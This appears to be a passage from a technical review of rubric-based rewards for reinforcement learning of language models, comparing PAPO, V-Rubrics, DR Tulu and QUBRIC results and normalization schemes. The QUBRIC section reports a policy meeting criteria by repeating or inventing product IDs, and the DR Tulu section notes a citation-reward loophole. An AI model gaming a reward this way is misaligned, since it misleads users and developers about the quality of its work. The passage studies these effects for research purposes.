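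PAPO improved the average over six benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.3 points for all five base models, with three runs each. Two other experiments gave evidence against simpler explanations for the gain. Replacing the rubric scores with random scores did worse than using the answer check alone, so the policy did not benefit just from having some signal in every group. Rewarding length among correct answers reached 47.0% but later fell to 40.5%.

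With separate normalization, a correct answer always scores above the wrong ones in a group of eight responses, however poor its reasoning score, but not always in a group of 16. If eight of the 16 answers are correct and only one of those eight has flawed reasoning, that answer gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while the wrong answers get −1.

Judge errors also matter more, because the rubric score is the only signal when every answer is correct. On correct responses, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time. If its errors were independent, 36% of all-correct groups of eight would contain at least one wrong score. A stronger judge with a five-level scale raised PAPO's OlympiadBench result to 54.7%, so the default judge limited its gains.

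### Credit for wrong answers, with a veto

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives rubric credit even to wrong answers. The paper trains an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote around seven criteria for each question from a reference answer. Apart from a small format component, the reward is split equally between the answer check and the weighted rubric score. If the judge finds a mistake listed as a pitfall, the response loses credit on both the answer check and the rubric.

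| Reward | Four general and academic benchmarks | Seven math, chart and logic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Answer check only | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Answer check and rubric, normalized as one sum | 67.74 | not reported |
| Answer check and each criterion normalized separately | 68.04 | 62.45 |

In the last row, the credit for a criterion also covers only the text up to the sentence that the judge cites as evidence. This change and separate normalization together added 0.30 points, much less than the 1.49 from adding the rubric. The comparison with the answer check is imperfect because that run used a batch size of 480 and the rubric run used 192, with one random seed for both.

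Rubric credit for wrong answers helped in V-Rubrics but hurt in C-GRPO. One likely reason is that the V-Rubrics questions were hard. The starting model got all eight trial answers wrong on 36% of them, so an answer check would rarely find a correct response to reward on those questions. C-GRPO's rule would also have given no signal when every response in a group was wrong. The criteria differ too. Those in V-Rubrics state facts from a reference answer, so a wrong answer earns credit only for the facts it gets right.

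The veto resembles RLR3's mask, but forbidden mistakes trigger it instead of failed essential criteria. Tian and colleagues did not test training without the veto, so its contribution is unknown. The veto also makes the pitfalls' weights of −1 and −2 irrelevant, because any violation removes all credit. If a rubric has two pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, about 10% of responses without either mistake earn nothing. The judge is given the response and the criterion but not the image, so it can't catch a pitfall that misdescribes the image.

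### Format, search and citation rewards

Agents that use tools usually get further rewards for following the output format. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. The main reward was a rubric score, with criteria that a model revised during training. Three other rewards supplemented it:

- The format reward gave 0.5 for putting the answer between the required tags, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search query.
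- The search reward rose by a third with each search, up to three.
- The citation reward gave 60% of its credit for how well the cited passages supported the claims and 40% for the share of citations that pointed to a retrieved passage.

The format reward reached its maximum of 1.0 early and gave little signal afterwards, because every response received the same score. Before then, it can have a large influence. If half the responses lack the answer tags, the format reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.11 for a rubric of 20 independent criteria. With equal weights, the policy would learn the format before the content.

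This works only if the format reward is large enough to have a noticeable effect, which it probably was not in the GDPO run without division by the standard deviation. C-GRPO avoids the problem by setting the whole reward to 0 after a format error.

Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by continuing training from a step-650 checkpoint to step 1300 with and without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, a difference too small to favor either version. Both runs had already trained with the citation reward before step 650, so the test covers only the later phase. Over the full training run, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 on a benchmark of scientific questions, but the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from the citation reward in the first 650 steps.

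The citation reward also has a loophole because it gives full credit for support to claims that need no citation. A report with one well-supported citation and otherwise only obvious statements could therefore earn the maximum. Rubric criteria that require specific content counteract this, but only if they carry enough weight.

### General and prompt-specific criteria

A rubric can itself combine two kinds of reward. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, use general criteria that apply to every prompt, such as not inventing products, and specific criteria written for one prompt. Their reward normalizes each set by its own total weight before adding them:

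$$r = 0.3\,\frac{\sum_{g} w_g v_g}{\sum_{g} w_g} + 0.7\,\frac{\sum_{j} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

The first fraction covers the general criteria and the second the specific ones. If a developer instead pooled five general criteria with the specific ones at equal weight, the general criteria would make up 56% of the reward for a prompt with four specific criteria and 24% for a prompt with 16. Normalizing the two groups separately fixes the general criteria's assigned share at 30%, but their effective weight can still vary.

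The researchers tested the combination on a 32-billion-parameter shopping assistant, which is larger than the policies in most rubric studies. The last three columns give error rates, so lower is better.

| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated products | Invented product IDs | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 54.84 | 2.82% | 11.30% | 0.58% |
| Specific criteria only | 69.72 | 13.16% | 29.48% | 3.50% |
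| Five general criteria added | 68.83 | 1.56% | 7.67% | 1.98% |

With specific criteria alone, the policy met some requirements by repeating or inventing products. Adding five general criteria removed most of this behavior and lowered helpfulness by less than one point. Another 13 general criteria reduced invented product IDs further, to 5.47%, but required 13 more judge calls per response.

One measure of helpfulness, a judge's overall rating, stayed between 67.2 and 68.7 when the weight of the general criteria was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. It fell to 65.9 at 0.5 and to 57.4 when the general criteria were the whole reward. The experiment measured only helpfulness, so it does not show how small the weight could be without the invented products returning.

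### Different prompts in one training run

The QUBRIC experiments also show why a developer might want to mix prompt types. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model either on instructions whose constraints a program can check or on their rubric-scored prompts. Training on checkable constraints raised the score on IFEval, which tests strict format instructions, from 84.0 to 89.4, but lowered the score on difficult open-ended prompts from 71.0 to 63.8. Rubric training lowered the IFEval score to 82.3 and raised the open-ended score to 76.5. They did not train on both kinds of prompts in one run, but large developers do combine them, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

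Because every non-uniform group has the same weight in a GRPO update, an answer check with scores of 0 and 1 does not outweigh a rubric whose scores lie between 0.6 and 0.7. The balance depends on how many groups of each kind are uniform. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have answer checks and half have rubrics, and 5% of the rubric groups are uniform, about what one study found for pass/fail verdicts. If 40% of the answer-check groups are uniform, answer checks supply 39% of the groups that provide a signal. If 69% are uniform, the level PAPO reports late in training, that share falls to 25%. The developer would then need about three answer-check prompts per rubric prompt for the two kinds to contribute equally.

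Equal balance may not be the right aim, because the policy already solves the problems in many of the uniform groups. Replacing those prompts with harder ones, as *DAPO* does by resampling, would restore the signal without changing the ratio of prompts.

In variants that do not divide by each group's standard deviation, reward scales matter, and an answer check changes the policy more than a long rubric does. Normalizing over the whole batch would not change this imbalance. Dividing each reward type by its own typical standard deviation would put the two on one scale without magnifying small differences within single groups.

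Response length adds another imbalance. PAPO's version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each response first, so a short solution counts as much as a long report. C-GRPO pools the tokens of all responses in a group. Pooling tokens this way over a mixed batch would make a 5,000-token report count five times as much as a 1,000-token math solution.

DR Tulu avoided these problems by separating the tasks. It used short questions with known answers only in the earlier stage, when the model imitated example responses. Reinforcement learning then used only long-form prompts with rubrics, and average accuracy on three sets of short questions still rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The same separation did not preserve strict format-following in the QUBRIC experiments, where rubric training alone lowered the IFEval score by 1.7 points.
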